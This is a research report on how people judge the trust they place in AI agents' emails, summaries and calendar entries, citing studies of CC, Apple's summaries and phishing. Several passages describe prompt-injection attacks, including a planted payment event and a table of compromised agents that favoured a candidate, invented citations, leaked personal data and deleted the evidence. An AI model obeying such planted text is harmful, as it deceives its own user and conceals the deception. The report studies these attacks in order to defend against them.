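# How users calibrate trust in content produced by their own AI agents

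## What it means to trust an agent's work to the right degree

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by reading data and taking actions such as writing, sending or scheduling. Many agents now leave their work in personal spaces, which are places people regard as their own and normally trust, such as an inbox, a document folder or a calendar. An artifact is any lasting item an agent leaves there, such as a summary, a draft reply or a calendar event. Unlike an answer in a chat window, which scrolls out of view, an artifact stays among things the user wrote or accepted, and the user may act on it days later.

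Trust calibration is the match between people's confidence in a system and how well the system performs. Much of the research on it developed around autopilots, ships and factory controls. An assistant inside someone's own email account raises the same problem, but its work arrives where people are least in the habit of checking.

### Google's CC

One example is CC, an experimental agent from Google Labs that launched on 16 December 2025 (Google, 2025). It runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and connects to the user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive and to the wider web. Each morning it emails the user a briefing titled "Your Day Ahead", which combines the day's schedule, tasks and updates into one summary. Google gives the examples of a bill to pay and an appointment to prepare for.

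According to Google Labs' sign-up page, *CC*, the agent may also prepare unrequested email drafts as part of the briefing. When the user asks, it creates events directly on the calendar, listing only the user. The Q&A in Google Labs' *Get ahead of your day with CC* states that the agent can email only its user, and that it replies to the user privately even when the user adds it to a thread with other people. This restriction protects other people from the agent's mistakes, but it also makes the user the only reader, so nobody else can notice when a briefing is wrong.

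Google Labs warns users about mistakes in one sentence: "CC can make mistakes and its responses don't reflect Google's views." It then advises them to consult a qualified professional on medical, legal or financial matters. The warning is true, but it is very little help to someone reading a particular briefing because it includes nothing about how often mistakes occur or where they tend to fall. The advice to consult a professional doesn't help with everyday details, such as the date of a school concert.

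By late 2026 the product had split in two. The personal briefing became Daily Brief, a feature of the Gemini app. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) presented it in May as built on CC's success. Paying subscribers got it first. 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (2026) reported that Google opened it to everyone in the United States in September. It sorts items under "Top of mind", "FYI" and "Looking ahead", and draws on past Gemini chats as well as email and calendar. In Droid Life's *Google Makes Gemini’s Daily Brief a Free Feature* (2026), a reviewer whose own CC had turned into Daily Brief reported looking at it every day.

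The name CC, meanwhile, went to a household assistant, announced on 17 September in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026). *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026) explained that this CC has its own Google account and that up to six people can share material with it. It sees only what they choose to share. It uses that material to write a joint briefing, put dates on a family calendar or task list, and fill in permission slips and registration forms. Google says CC asks when it lacks a detail, and it does not submit forms or payments on its own. It is still an experiment, open to people in the United States with a personal Google account, and new users join a waitlist.

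### Error, overreach and outside steering

Suppose a school emails a parent that sports day is on Thursday the 14th, and the parent's agent creates a calendar event from the email. Several different things can go wrong with that event.

The agent might wrongly put sports day on Friday. This is an honest error, because the agent was doing what the user wanted and working from genuine material. Honest errors include misread dates, dropped conditions and invented details. The original email is still in the inbox, so a parent who compares it with the agent's version will probably find the mistake.

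The agent might instead enter the right day when the parent had wanted to decide first whether to go. Checking the event against the email would not reveal this mistake, because the details are accurate and the fault is that the parent had not authorised the entry. Permissions also differ between products. The original CC created events when asked, while the household version routinely adds dates it finds in shared material, so the same unrequested entry would be overreach in the original and normal service in the household version.

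*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of intervention. An agent can *prepare* material without presenting it, *suggest* something for the user to review, or *execute* an action without further confirmation. In a scenario-based study with 30 participants, trust dropped sharply after one case in which an agent misjudged how far to go, even though the outcome of the task was correct. Later good behaviour did not necessarily restore that trust. The study is thin evidence about how people treat an agent they have used for months, but it suggests that people lose trust in an agent for overreaching, separately from whether it makes errors.

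An agent also seems able to have one of these failings without the other. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and surrounding software in simulated situations lasting several days. Scores for doing useful work correctly were only weakly correlated (r = 0.34) with scores for choosing the right depth of intervention, so an agent that rarely gets a date wrong may still ask at the wrong times.

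Someone other than the user or the agent's developer can also cause an agent to produce a bad artifact. A language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the body of a stranger's email as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts it should obey. An outsider can therefore plant text worded as an instruction in material the agent will read. If the agent treats that text as a real instruction, the attack is called prompt injection. The outsider doesn't need a password and, if the agent reads email, may only need to send it a message.

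In the sports-day case, the planted text might tell any assistant handling the message to add a "fee due" event with a link to a payment page. The parent would then find a tidy calendar entry from their own agent, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. Developers train models to ignore such text and screen incoming material for it, with imperfect results. The Decoder's *Google launches new AI agent to help plan your day* noted at CC's launch that agents with access to private data bring familiar security concerns. Researchers have since demonstrated prompt injections against email summaries and tested people whose agents had been turned against them.

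The newer CC's design makes it harder, but not impossible, for outsiders to get text to the agent. The agent sees only what family members share with it, so it won't see most of the junk in their inboxes. But members can also set up automatic forwarding for, say, everything from a school's address, and anyone who can get text into those messages can get it to the agent.

These categories sort faults by cause, and one incident can fall under two of them. For example, an injected instruction might well produce an action the user never authorised. Separating the causes still matters because they leave different traces. An honest error usually conflicts with the source material, while overreach conflicts with the user's wishes. Steered content may conflict with nothing the user can easily see, since its author wanted it to look legitimate.

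### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "I trust it" can mean a feeling, a habit or a verdict on the thing itself. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work draws on heavily, separates these. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help achieve the user's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, which for artifacts means acting on one without checking it. The review places intentions between trust and reliance, following an older model of how attitudes lead to action. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes what the user intends to do, and whether the user does it depends on circumstances.

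"Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", as they put it. Operators who trust a system may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. With an agent's briefing, lack of time often increases reliance instead. Someone late for a train acts on the platform number in the morning email, whatever they think of the agent, because they don't have time to look it up. A bookkeeper may think highly of an agent and still check every invoice because the employer requires it. So a questionnaire about trust and a record of what people clicked can disagree even when both are accurate. Oh and colleagues also count willingness to rely as part of trust, which makes their results hard to compare directly with studies that separate attitude from behaviour.

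An agent's trustworthiness is how dependable its work actually is, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Lee and See refer to the automation's true capabilities, a description that is mostly adequate for a machine in a paper mill but seems too narrow for an agent that handles email. A capable agent that summarises emails very well is still not dependable if it follows any instruction a stranger slips into one.

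The established terms for mismatched trust are misuse, which is relying on automation when it isn't warranted, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. A person who double-checks every line of every briefing is closer to disuse than misuse, and it isn't obvious in advance which is the worse mistake.

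*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance, an idea it credits to earlier work by Muir. No user achieves an exact match, so a more workable standard is that trust should rise and fall with how dependable the content is.

Lee and See add two refinements. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if an agent's accuracy falls from 99% to 90% and the user's confidence barely changes. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust applies to particular functions instead of the whole system. Trust has some functional specificity if the user has learned to believe an agent's dates and doubt its sums, but none if the user simply "trusts CC".

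### Why the right average can hide every fault

All of this describes a person's attitude to a whole system, or at best to one of its functions. But users have to judge one artifact at a time, and having the right level of trust in the system overall may not help them judge a particular artifact.

If an agent produces 1,000 artifacts and 20 are faulty, its reliability is 98%. A user who accepts all of them relies on the agent 100% of the time. By a crude measure of calibration, this user is doing very well, because reliance and reliability differ by only two percentage points, yet the user catches none of the 20 faults.

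Two counts bring out what the average conceals. A *hit* is a faulty artifact that the user flags as faulty. A *false alarm* is a sound artifact that the user flags by mistake. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell the two sorts of artifact apart, and it shows up as a hit rate well above the false-alarm rate. Here is how four imaginary users would do on the same 1,000 artifacts, with expected values for those who flag at random:

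| User's habit | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Judgements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Flags 20 at random | 0.4 | 19.6 | 96.1% |
| Flags half at random | 10 | 490 | 50.0% |
| Reads carefully and flags 50 | 16 | 34 | 96.2% |

The user who flags 20 of the 1,000 artifacts at random accepts 98% of the agent's work, which matches the agent's reliability. This user is perfectly calibrated on average, but can expect to catch fewer than one of the 20 faults. The careful reader catches 16 of them, yet scores worse on overall accuracy than the user who never looks, because the reader's 34 false alarms outnumber the 16 hits. When faults are rare, users can score higher on overall accuracy by not checking, so researchers who report only that measure can easily mistake a credulous group for a skilled one.

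The user who flags half of everything shows a different trap. Ten faults caught looks like a large improvement on none, but this person has no idea which artifacts are bad and has merely become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics from which these terms come, separates suspicion from discrimination with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

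Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Anyone who flags at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero, however many artifacts they flag. The careful reader has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, which gives a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.82), or roughly 2.7. A warning or label that raises both hits and false alarms may have made people more wary without helping them tell faulty artifacts from sound ones.

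Discrimination is related to what Lee and See call resolution, which involves noticing that one system, or one state of a system, is better than another. Discrimination is harder because the user has to tell good work from bad within the output of a single agent. In a ten-item briefing, for example, the reader may have to notice that only the fourth item is wrong, even though the agent wrote all ten in the same tone.

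### When a check is worth making

Careful reading takes time, so it isn't worth doing for everything. Whether to check an artifact depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that it is faulty, the chance *d* that a check would find an existing fault, the loss *L* that finding the fault would avoid, and the cost *c* of checking, in money or in time converted to money.

A user who does not check expects to lose p × L. A user who does check pays *c* for certain and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L through faults that the check misses. Checking is the cheaper course when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL, and that simplifies to:

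p × d × L > c

Suppose that 1% of an agent's artifacts are faulty, that a check finds 80% of faults, and that each check costs $1, or about two minutes for someone who values an hour at $30. An artifact that tells the user to pay a $500 invoice is worth checking, because the check saves an average of $4 (0.01 × 0.8 × $500). Checking a calendar entry that would cost $20 to correct saves an average of only 16 cents, so it isn't worth the dollar. Under these assumptions, a check is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than $125, because it takes an average of 125 checks to find one.

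So with these numbers, a user who lets small calendar entries through unread is trusting the agent to the right degree, even though some of those entries will be wrong.

Verification cost, the time and effort in *c*, is the quantity that a designer can most easily change. At $30 an hour, 16 cents covers about 19 seconds of checking. If a link beside the calendar event opened the original email at the right line, and reading it took ten seconds, checking would be worthwhile even for the $20 slip. Discrimination works on *p* instead. Suppose a user has learned that one in ten artifacts of a recognisable sort is faulty, perhaps those the agent took from photographed receipts. Checking a $20 item of that sort would gain the user $1.60 on average, more than the dollar the check costs, so those are the only small items the user should check.

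The simple form leaves out the cost of false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects 3% of sound artifacts, and each wrong rejection costs $10 in delay and apologies, false alarms add about 30 cents to the cost of each check. Checking the invoice is still easily worthwhile, but checking an item worth $130 no longer is.

A more serious weakness is that the rule treats *p*, *d* and *L* as independent. That may be roughly fair for honest errors, since an agent's chance of misreading a date doesn't depend on what the date is for. But outsiders who plant text prefer to target invoices over dental appointments, so *p* will tend to be highest where *L* is high. They also write their text to survive the obvious check, which lowers *d*. Suppose a glance that finds 80% of honest errors finds only 10% of well-made forgeries. With *p* still at 1%, checking the $500 invoice is then worth 50 cents, which no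 longer covers the cost of the check. The danger is as large as before, so the sensible response is to find a better check, such as ringing the supplier on a number the user already had.

The timing of a check matters for unauthorised actions because *L* counts only the loss that the check can still prevent, and looking at an email after an agent has sent it prevents almost nothing. This is the reasoning behind approval steps in products such as Gemini Spark, a more active agent that works in Gmail and Google Docs. Google says Spark should ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails. Asking for approval puts the check at the point where most of *L* is still avoidable, although people may not read the requests properly.

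### Why rare faults teach so little

To apply the rule, users need a value for *p*, the chance that an artifact is faulty, and they mostly have to guess it. From CC's notice, they know only that *p* is above zero. They can learn more from experience when faults are common. If an agent gets one artifact in ten wrong, the chance of it producing 30 in a row without a fault is only about 4%, so a month of daily use will nearly always expose the problem.

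This does not work when faults are rarer. An agent that errs once in 100 artifacts has a 74% chance of producing 30 sound ones in a row, and one that errs once in 1,000 has a 97% chance. A month without errors is likely with either agent, so it barely helps the user tell them apart. Yet the difference determines whether the user should check the $500 invoice. A check is worth $4 at a 1% error rate but only 40 cents at 0.1%, which is less than it costs.

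No user sees every fault in an agent's work. If one artifact in 100 is faulty, a user who checks one in ten, with an 80% chance of finding a fault in each faulty artifact they check, will find a fault about once in 1,250 artifacts. The user counts the other faulty artifacts as successes, at least until one causes a problem, and by then may not connect the problem with the agent. Checking less therefore makes the agent look more reliable, which seems to justify checking even less.

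*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that an agent that has handled one task correctly can be counted on to handle the next one like it. The benchmark, which Google researchers released in November 2026, contains 544 short questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored the answers in more than one way.

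On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When one success across repeated tries was enough, they solved every family of question variants. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it reliably ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The leading models were able to answer these questions but did not do so every time.

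The single-try score is close to a user's daily experience, in which nearly everything is right, but the decision to stop checking should depend on the consistent score. An agent that reads one supplier's invoice correctly may still misread the next. Even with the best models, inferring continued success from one correct answer fails for about one family of similar questions in seven. A user's sense of what is difficult is also a poor guide, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. People reasonably save their checking for work that looks hard, so they can miss these faults in work that looks trivial. Kelly and colleagues expect such inconsistency to leave people confused about where models are worth using, though they tested models and not users.

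The percentages should not be applied to CC or Daily Brief. Each original question went into the benchmark only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the collection is harder for models than an average morning's email. The questions are also single exchanges, while an agent that searches an inbox and then writes to a calendar can go wrong at more steps. The findings on visual perception do look relevant to the household CC, which accepts photographs and receipts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with it than with text.

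Learning *p* from experience alone can take months. To be 95% confident that fewer than one artifact in 100 is faulty, a user would have to check about 300 in a row and find no faults, which would take ten months at one briefing a day. Google launched CC in December 2025 and introduced its successor the following May, so a subscriber who had checked every briefing since launch would have been only about halfway through when the product changed.

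## Why content in a familiar place is believed

Users who can't learn an agent's error rate from experience have to judge its work by other cues, and the most obvious is where the work appears. Until recently, people had usually typed or accepted the entries in their calendars, so they had little reason to doubt them.

The worry about agents is that people judge messages largely by easily noticed cues, such as a known name, a familiar layout and relevance to their current task, and an agent's artifact has those cues whether or not its content is right. If so, users will come to trust faulty artifacts about as much as sound ones.

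The idea that users believe content because it is in a familiar place seems mostly right for plausible faults but mostly wrong for absurd ones. The evidence is also better for familiar names than for familiar places, which is a limitation because the places are what make agents a new problem.

### What people go by

Much of the evidence comes from research on phishing, in which a fraudster impersonates someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) ran a harmless attack on students at Indiana University. They used public social network pages to identify students' friends, then sent each student a forged email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a site that asked for the student's university password, although the site's address plainly wasn't the university's. A comparison group got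 the same message from an invented person with a university email address.

Of the 487 students who heard from a "friend", 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16%) of the 94 who heard from the stranger. The share who followed the link must have been at least this high in each group, because students had to follow it to enter a password.

A programming mistake created a third test by sending 260 students a message addressed to somebody else and supposedly written by the students themselves. Even so, 139 of them (53%) entered their passwords. Familiar names apparently persuaded many students even when the message made no sense.

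But both of the main groups received the email in their own inboxes, and most people who got it from a stranger didn't hand over a password. The inbox alone did not persuade them. This is unsurprising, because people know that anyone can write to their inbox. Place should matter more in a document folder or a calendar, where text from strangers is less common. An agent's morning briefing also arrives in the inbox, but it is more like the friend's message than the stranger's, because the user knows the sender and expects to hear from it.

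The closest evidence about the place itself comes from comments students left on a blog after the study. Many were convinced that the researchers had hacked their email accounts, because they could think of no other way for a friend's name to appear on a message the friend hadn't sent. These were only the people who chose to comment, but they seem to have thought their email was much more secure than it was. Some mail services add to the problem by showing a contact's photo on forged mail.

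A familiar layout also makes content more believable. In *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) asked 22 people to sort real websites from fakes. The best fake copied a bank's home page at an address with two v's in place of a w, and it fooled 20 of them. Seventeen people mentioned the page's content as a reason for their decision, and two cited an animated bear because they thought it would take a lot of effort to copy. The five people who looked only at the content of pages, and never at the address bar, got the five lowest scores in the study.

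Appearances also misled people about real sites. 77% of participants judged a genuine E*Trade page to be fake; it had a plain design for mobile phones and an unfamiliar address. Across the 19 scored sites, participants recognised an average of about 53% of the fakes and wrongly rejected about 25% of the real sites. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.8, compared with 2.7 for the imaginary careful reader in the previous section. These participants knew they were looking for fakes. They were less guarded in ordinary life; all of them told Dhamija et al. that they regularly click on links from friends and colleagues.

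Both experiments are about 20 years old, and people have since had a lot of practice with phishing. A more recent study, *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), concerns the third cue, fit with current business. In it, 180 working adults in the United States supplied details of their jobs, which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used to write phishing emails aimed at them. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most personal also included the recipient's name, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's name and a shared project.

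In a survey by Francia and colleagues, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of the least personal emails and 43.0% of the most personal. Because they were reporting what they would do and had been told the emails were simulated phishing, this gap can't be compared with the much larger one between friend and stranger. The survey contained no genuine emails, so it can't show how well participants would have told them from phishing.

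Participants said that accurate details made an email convincing and wrong ones showed it was fake. One person rejected a request to bring lesson plans because their job doesn't involve any. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative. For example, one participant would normally look for a document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking on a link to it.

The first premise needs amending, because people use cues that take little effort to check but also notice when something conflicts with what they already know. Fit with what a reader knows is a sign of accuracy only when the reader knows enough to spot an error. For example, a parent who knows that sports day is always on a Thursday will question an entry for Friday, but a parent whose child has just started at the school has no reason to.

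### When every artifact has the same cues

It is reasonable to judge ordinary email by names and fit. A cue is informative if it appears more often in sound messages than in faulty ones, as names and fit usually do in email.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 emails someone receives are fraudulent. Suppose also that 90% of the genuine ones come from a known name and concern current business, while only 10% of the fraudulent ones manage both. These numbers are invented, but the pattern isn't far-fetched:

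| | Sound | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with the cues | 882 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Emails without them | 98 | 18 | 15.5% |
| Agent's artifacts, all with the cues | 980 | 20 | 2.0% |

A reader can reasonably relax when an email has the cues, because only about one such email in 440 is fraudulent. The agent in the bottom row has the same overall fault rate, 2%, but its name and layout appear on everything it produces, so they don't help the user judge whether a particular artifact is faulty. A user who trusts these cues as they would in email will estimate the chance of a fault at 0.2% when it is 2%.

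This affects whether a check is worthwhile. Under the earlier assumptions, a check costs $1 and finds 80% of faults. At the email rate, checking a $500 invoice saves about 90 cents on average, which is less than the check costs. At the agent's true rate, it saves $8.

The agent also avoids most of the slips that Francia and colleagues' participants noticed. It takes names and projects from the user's own mail, so it rarely has to guess them, and it delivers its work through a channel the user has chosen. These traits are useful in an assistant, but they leave the user with fewer signs that something is wrong.

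The table overstates the case in one respect, because fit can vary between artifacts even when the name and layout don't. A user will probably question a meeting the agent invented with someone they have never heard of, but probably won't question a real meeting the agent moved by an hour.

### Apple's summaries

Apple's notification summaries are a real example of the second premise. This Apple Intelligence feature uses AI to condense several alerts into one. In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple about a three-item summary of BBC news alerts. One item was the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The other two, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

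The reader saw all three items in the same type under the BBC's name, so nothing in their presentation distinguished the false one from the true ones. The false item wasn't absurd, and someone who hadn't followed the case closely would have known nothing that contradicted it. A small icon marked the alert as a summary, but heise online's *iOS 18.3* pointed out that the icon doesn't look like a sign of AI.

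Summaries of private messages could go wrong as well. According to heise online, one turned a hard mountain hike into a "suicide".

Summaries could also make scam messages harder to recognise. Crikey's *Apple's new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025) described an Australian user whose iPhone had summarised a fraudulent tax email and flagged it as a priority. The summary was a calm sentence stating that income tax of 751.23 Australian dollars was "pending preparation for Lodgement". Daswin De Silva, a professor of AI, told Crikey that summaries can remove the signs people use to judge whether a message is legitimate, so that scams and real messages look the same. This kind of software moves fraudulent emails from the second row of the table to the first.

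The email ranking had the same weakness. Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* (2024) reported that the first test version was marking phishing emails as priority, seemingly because it went by an email's text and ignored the sender's address. The five lowest scorers in Dhamija and colleagues' study used roughly the same strategy. heise online's *New AI sorting* later described a fake refund of 376 francs that reached the top of a Swiss journalist's "Important" inbox, where Apple Mail added the words "Time-sensitive transaction" and a shopping icon. The email named no company and pressed the reader to act at once, so its raw text gave more reason for suspicion than Apple's presentation of it.

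These cases show that false or fraudulent content can appear with cues that make it look trustworthy. How often this happens is unclear, because the cases come from screenshots and individual complaints, and Apple had not disclosed how many problems users had reported. Nobody measured how many readers believed the false headline or lost money to a promoted scam.

Apple first promised clearer labelling. In January 2025 it paused the summaries for news and entertainment apps, as BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. Other apps kept them, now in italics, and a new note in the settings warned that summaries "may contain errors". heise online doubted that italics would help much, because nobody can tell from italics that a text might be wrong. Since every summary is in italics, they are also another cue that doesn't vary with quality.

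Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that users could now choose summaries by category. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reported that anyone switching them on for news saw a red warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. The news summaries also carried the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", but 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* showed that summaries from other apps did not. Apple therefore gave the stronger label to the apps whose publishers had complained and kept the weaker one for private messages, where scams arrive.

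Reports are mixed on whether the summaries themselves improved. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* noted more strange news snippets during testing. About a month after iOS 26 came out, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* mentioned not having seen any reports of bad summaries.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence, though, because readers can only complain about errors they notice. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, compared summaries from Apple's model with the original texts to look for less noticeable errors. In 900 social scenarios written to be ambiguous, the model added an association that wasn't in the text 15% of the time. The rate is presumably lower for ordinary messages. But an invented detail that resolves an ambiguity makes the summary read more smoothly than the original, and a reader who sees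 only the summary can't tell that the detail was invented.

### Calendars

A calendar entry gives readers less to judge it by than an email does. It has a title, a time and perhaps a place or a link, but no prose whose tone might seem off. People also tend to check their calendar when they are about to act, which is a bad time to ask where an entry came from.

Strangers could add events to people's calendars before AI agents existed. An invitation travels by email as structured data, and some calendar programs display the event before the recipient answers. Spammers have used this to deliver advertisements and fraudulent links. Google Calendar users can limit this by having invitations appear automatically only if they know the sender, or only after they respond to the email. The first setting relies on the sender's identity, so it doesn't block an invitation from a friend's hijacked account.

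Agents can also let strangers' content into a calendar. Apple's AI features can now create calendar events from a description, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, and both versions of Google's CC create events too. If an agent reads a stranger's email and creates an event from it, the filter for unknown senders has no invitation to block. The user's own assistant adds the event, with the user's permission to write to the calendar. Someone who has blocked unknown senders could then trust the calendar more than before, despite having less reason to.

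The phishing experiments tested emails and websites, so they offer only indirect evidence of how much people trust calendar entries. The comments about channels in Francia and colleagues' survey suggest that an appointment would look less suspicious on a calendar than in an unexpected email, because a calendar is where appointments belong, but this is a guess from related evidence. A direct test would show people the same doubtful appointment in both places and compare how many acted on it.

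### Are people already wary of assistants?

One might object that this treats an assistant like a friend, when many people are suspicious of AI. Readers often rate text lower when it is labeled as AI. If people distrust whatever an assistant produces, a familiar setting may only offset that distrust.

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, provide some support for this. They showed 270 Reddit users in the United States a Reddit discussion about COVID-19 vaccines with a panel labelled "AI Assistant" beside it. The panel contained only a summary of the post for some participants, and a summary, topic tags and a fact-check for others. About half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

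Participants who saw three functions considered the assistant more versatile but didn't reliably trust it more. The explanation made no reliable difference to trust either. So an assistant doesn't gain trust just by appearing on a familiar page and showing more abilities, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that people believe content in a familiar place.

Mao and colleagues measured three kinds of trust in the assistant on scales from 1 to 7. It averaged 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence, meaning whether it had the user's interests in mind. Participants thought it quite competent but were close to neutral on its motives. Someone deciding whether to believe the assistant's entry for a dentist's appointment is mainly judging its competence, and may rely on the entry without feeling any warmth towards the assistant.

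The setting should also make people more guarded than a personal space would. A Reddit thread is public and full of strangers. The participants encountered the assistant only once, in a panel separate from the discussion, after the researchers had told them they were testing a new product. A user who finds an agent's entry among their own calendar entries has often chosen that agent and has probably seen it be right many times.

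Mao and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the assistant but did not test whether they acted on what it wrote. They had also checked its output for accuracy beforehand, so participants had no faulty summary to catch. Even if the wariness is real and lasts through months of use, it applies to the assistant as a whole and doesn't help a user tell a wrong date from a right one.

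## When a user's own agent has been turned against them

Some researchers have deliberately given people faulty work, and in one experiment the faults came from attacks on the participants' own agents. In agent-mediated deception, an outsider compromises an agent, for example by prompt injection, and the agent then misleads its user, whom the outsider never has to contact.

### From "is this safe?" to "is this done?"

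A user who asked an agent for a cover letter has already decided to engage with the result, whereas someone who gets an unexpected email with a link still has to make that decision. The user therefore checks whether the letter is there and suits the job, not whether it is safe. A competent attacker makes sure the agent still delivers a suitable letter.

People often accept work that their agent reports as done, even when nobody has attacked the agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with some knowledge of Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was right, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of these 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases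 where a hidden fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when there was one sound task in between.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the shift itself, because it compared the same people with and without an agent. Its 22 participants did eight web tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing eight others. The sites contained dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 59% of the tasks they did themselves and 66% of those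 they watched. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

That supports the idea only weakly, because the gap is about a dozen tasks out of 176 in each condition and could easily be chance. Supervising the agent also made people safer overall. Tang and colleagues write that participants fell for fewer manipulations in 14 of the 16 tasks, although their table shows improvements in ten, ties at 100% in four and declines in two. Part of the gain came from participants who stopped the task when the agent did something they didn't expect, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They didn't have to understand the manipulation to do this, but they did have to be watching the agent work, which a person who only receives a finished briefing can't do.

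### Nine compromised agents

The first large experiment on agent-mediated deception, published in February 2026, used HAT-Lab, a simulated working environment built for the study. The researchers recruited 303 people online. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and about half used AI tools every day. Each participant took on a role, such as a manager choosing between job candidates, and completed three of nine tasks with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacks worked in 98.9% of test runs, so almost everyone received manipulated work.

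| Task | How the agent went wrong | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | White text hidden in a job advert | Spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose a candidate | Instructions hidden in a CV | Favoured that candidate |
| Write a medical report | Instructions hidden in a depression questionnaire | Reported a falsely high risk |
| Assess a candidate's code | Instructions in the code's comments | Gave a flawed assessment |
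| Research a question | Instructions on a web page | Switched off its own search and invented citations |
| Recommend software | A false guide in its knowledge base | Recommended a malicious look-alike |
| Book an appointment and a flight | Poor separation between the two tasks | Mentioned heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Answer email | Commands in a message | Sent personal data to the attacker, then deleted the evidence |
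| Compare taxi fares | A false description of one of its tools | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

The booking task doesn't quite fit this section because nobody attacked the agent. The agent carried private information from one job into another on its own, which is closer to an ordinary error. The email task is closest to the agents this report mainly covers.

Participants saw one of three warnings. The mildest was a one-time notice at the start. Another was a persistent reminder, with a small icon and a warning beside every response. The strongest was an interrupting alert that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

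The questionnaire then asked whether participants had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, which gave rates of 8.6% with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Participants who had noticed something also described it, and the researchers judged whether the description matched the attack. By this stricter measure, participants identified 2.7% of attacks with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of people noticed the one-time notice itself.

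How much the alert helped depended on the task. Noticing rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web research, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the taxi fares and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The researchers attribute the difference to how much effort verification takes. Users can spot a stray German spelling just by reading the text, but they have to look up the real fare to detect a false one.

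The email task seems to have been harder still, because the agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. The chance that a check finds the fault, *d* in the earlier rule for when to check, may have been close to zero, and telling people to be careful can't do much in that situation.

### How people missed the attacks

The researchers describe six patterns of failure, which they illustrate with participants' comments. The first is *task-focused tunnelling*, in which people focus so hard on the job that they have no attention left for security. Another is *partial verification*. One student checked the first few items and, if they matched, trusted the rest. Checking a few items is a reasonable way to find out whether an agent is careless, but it works badly against an attacker, who may need to corrupt only one item.

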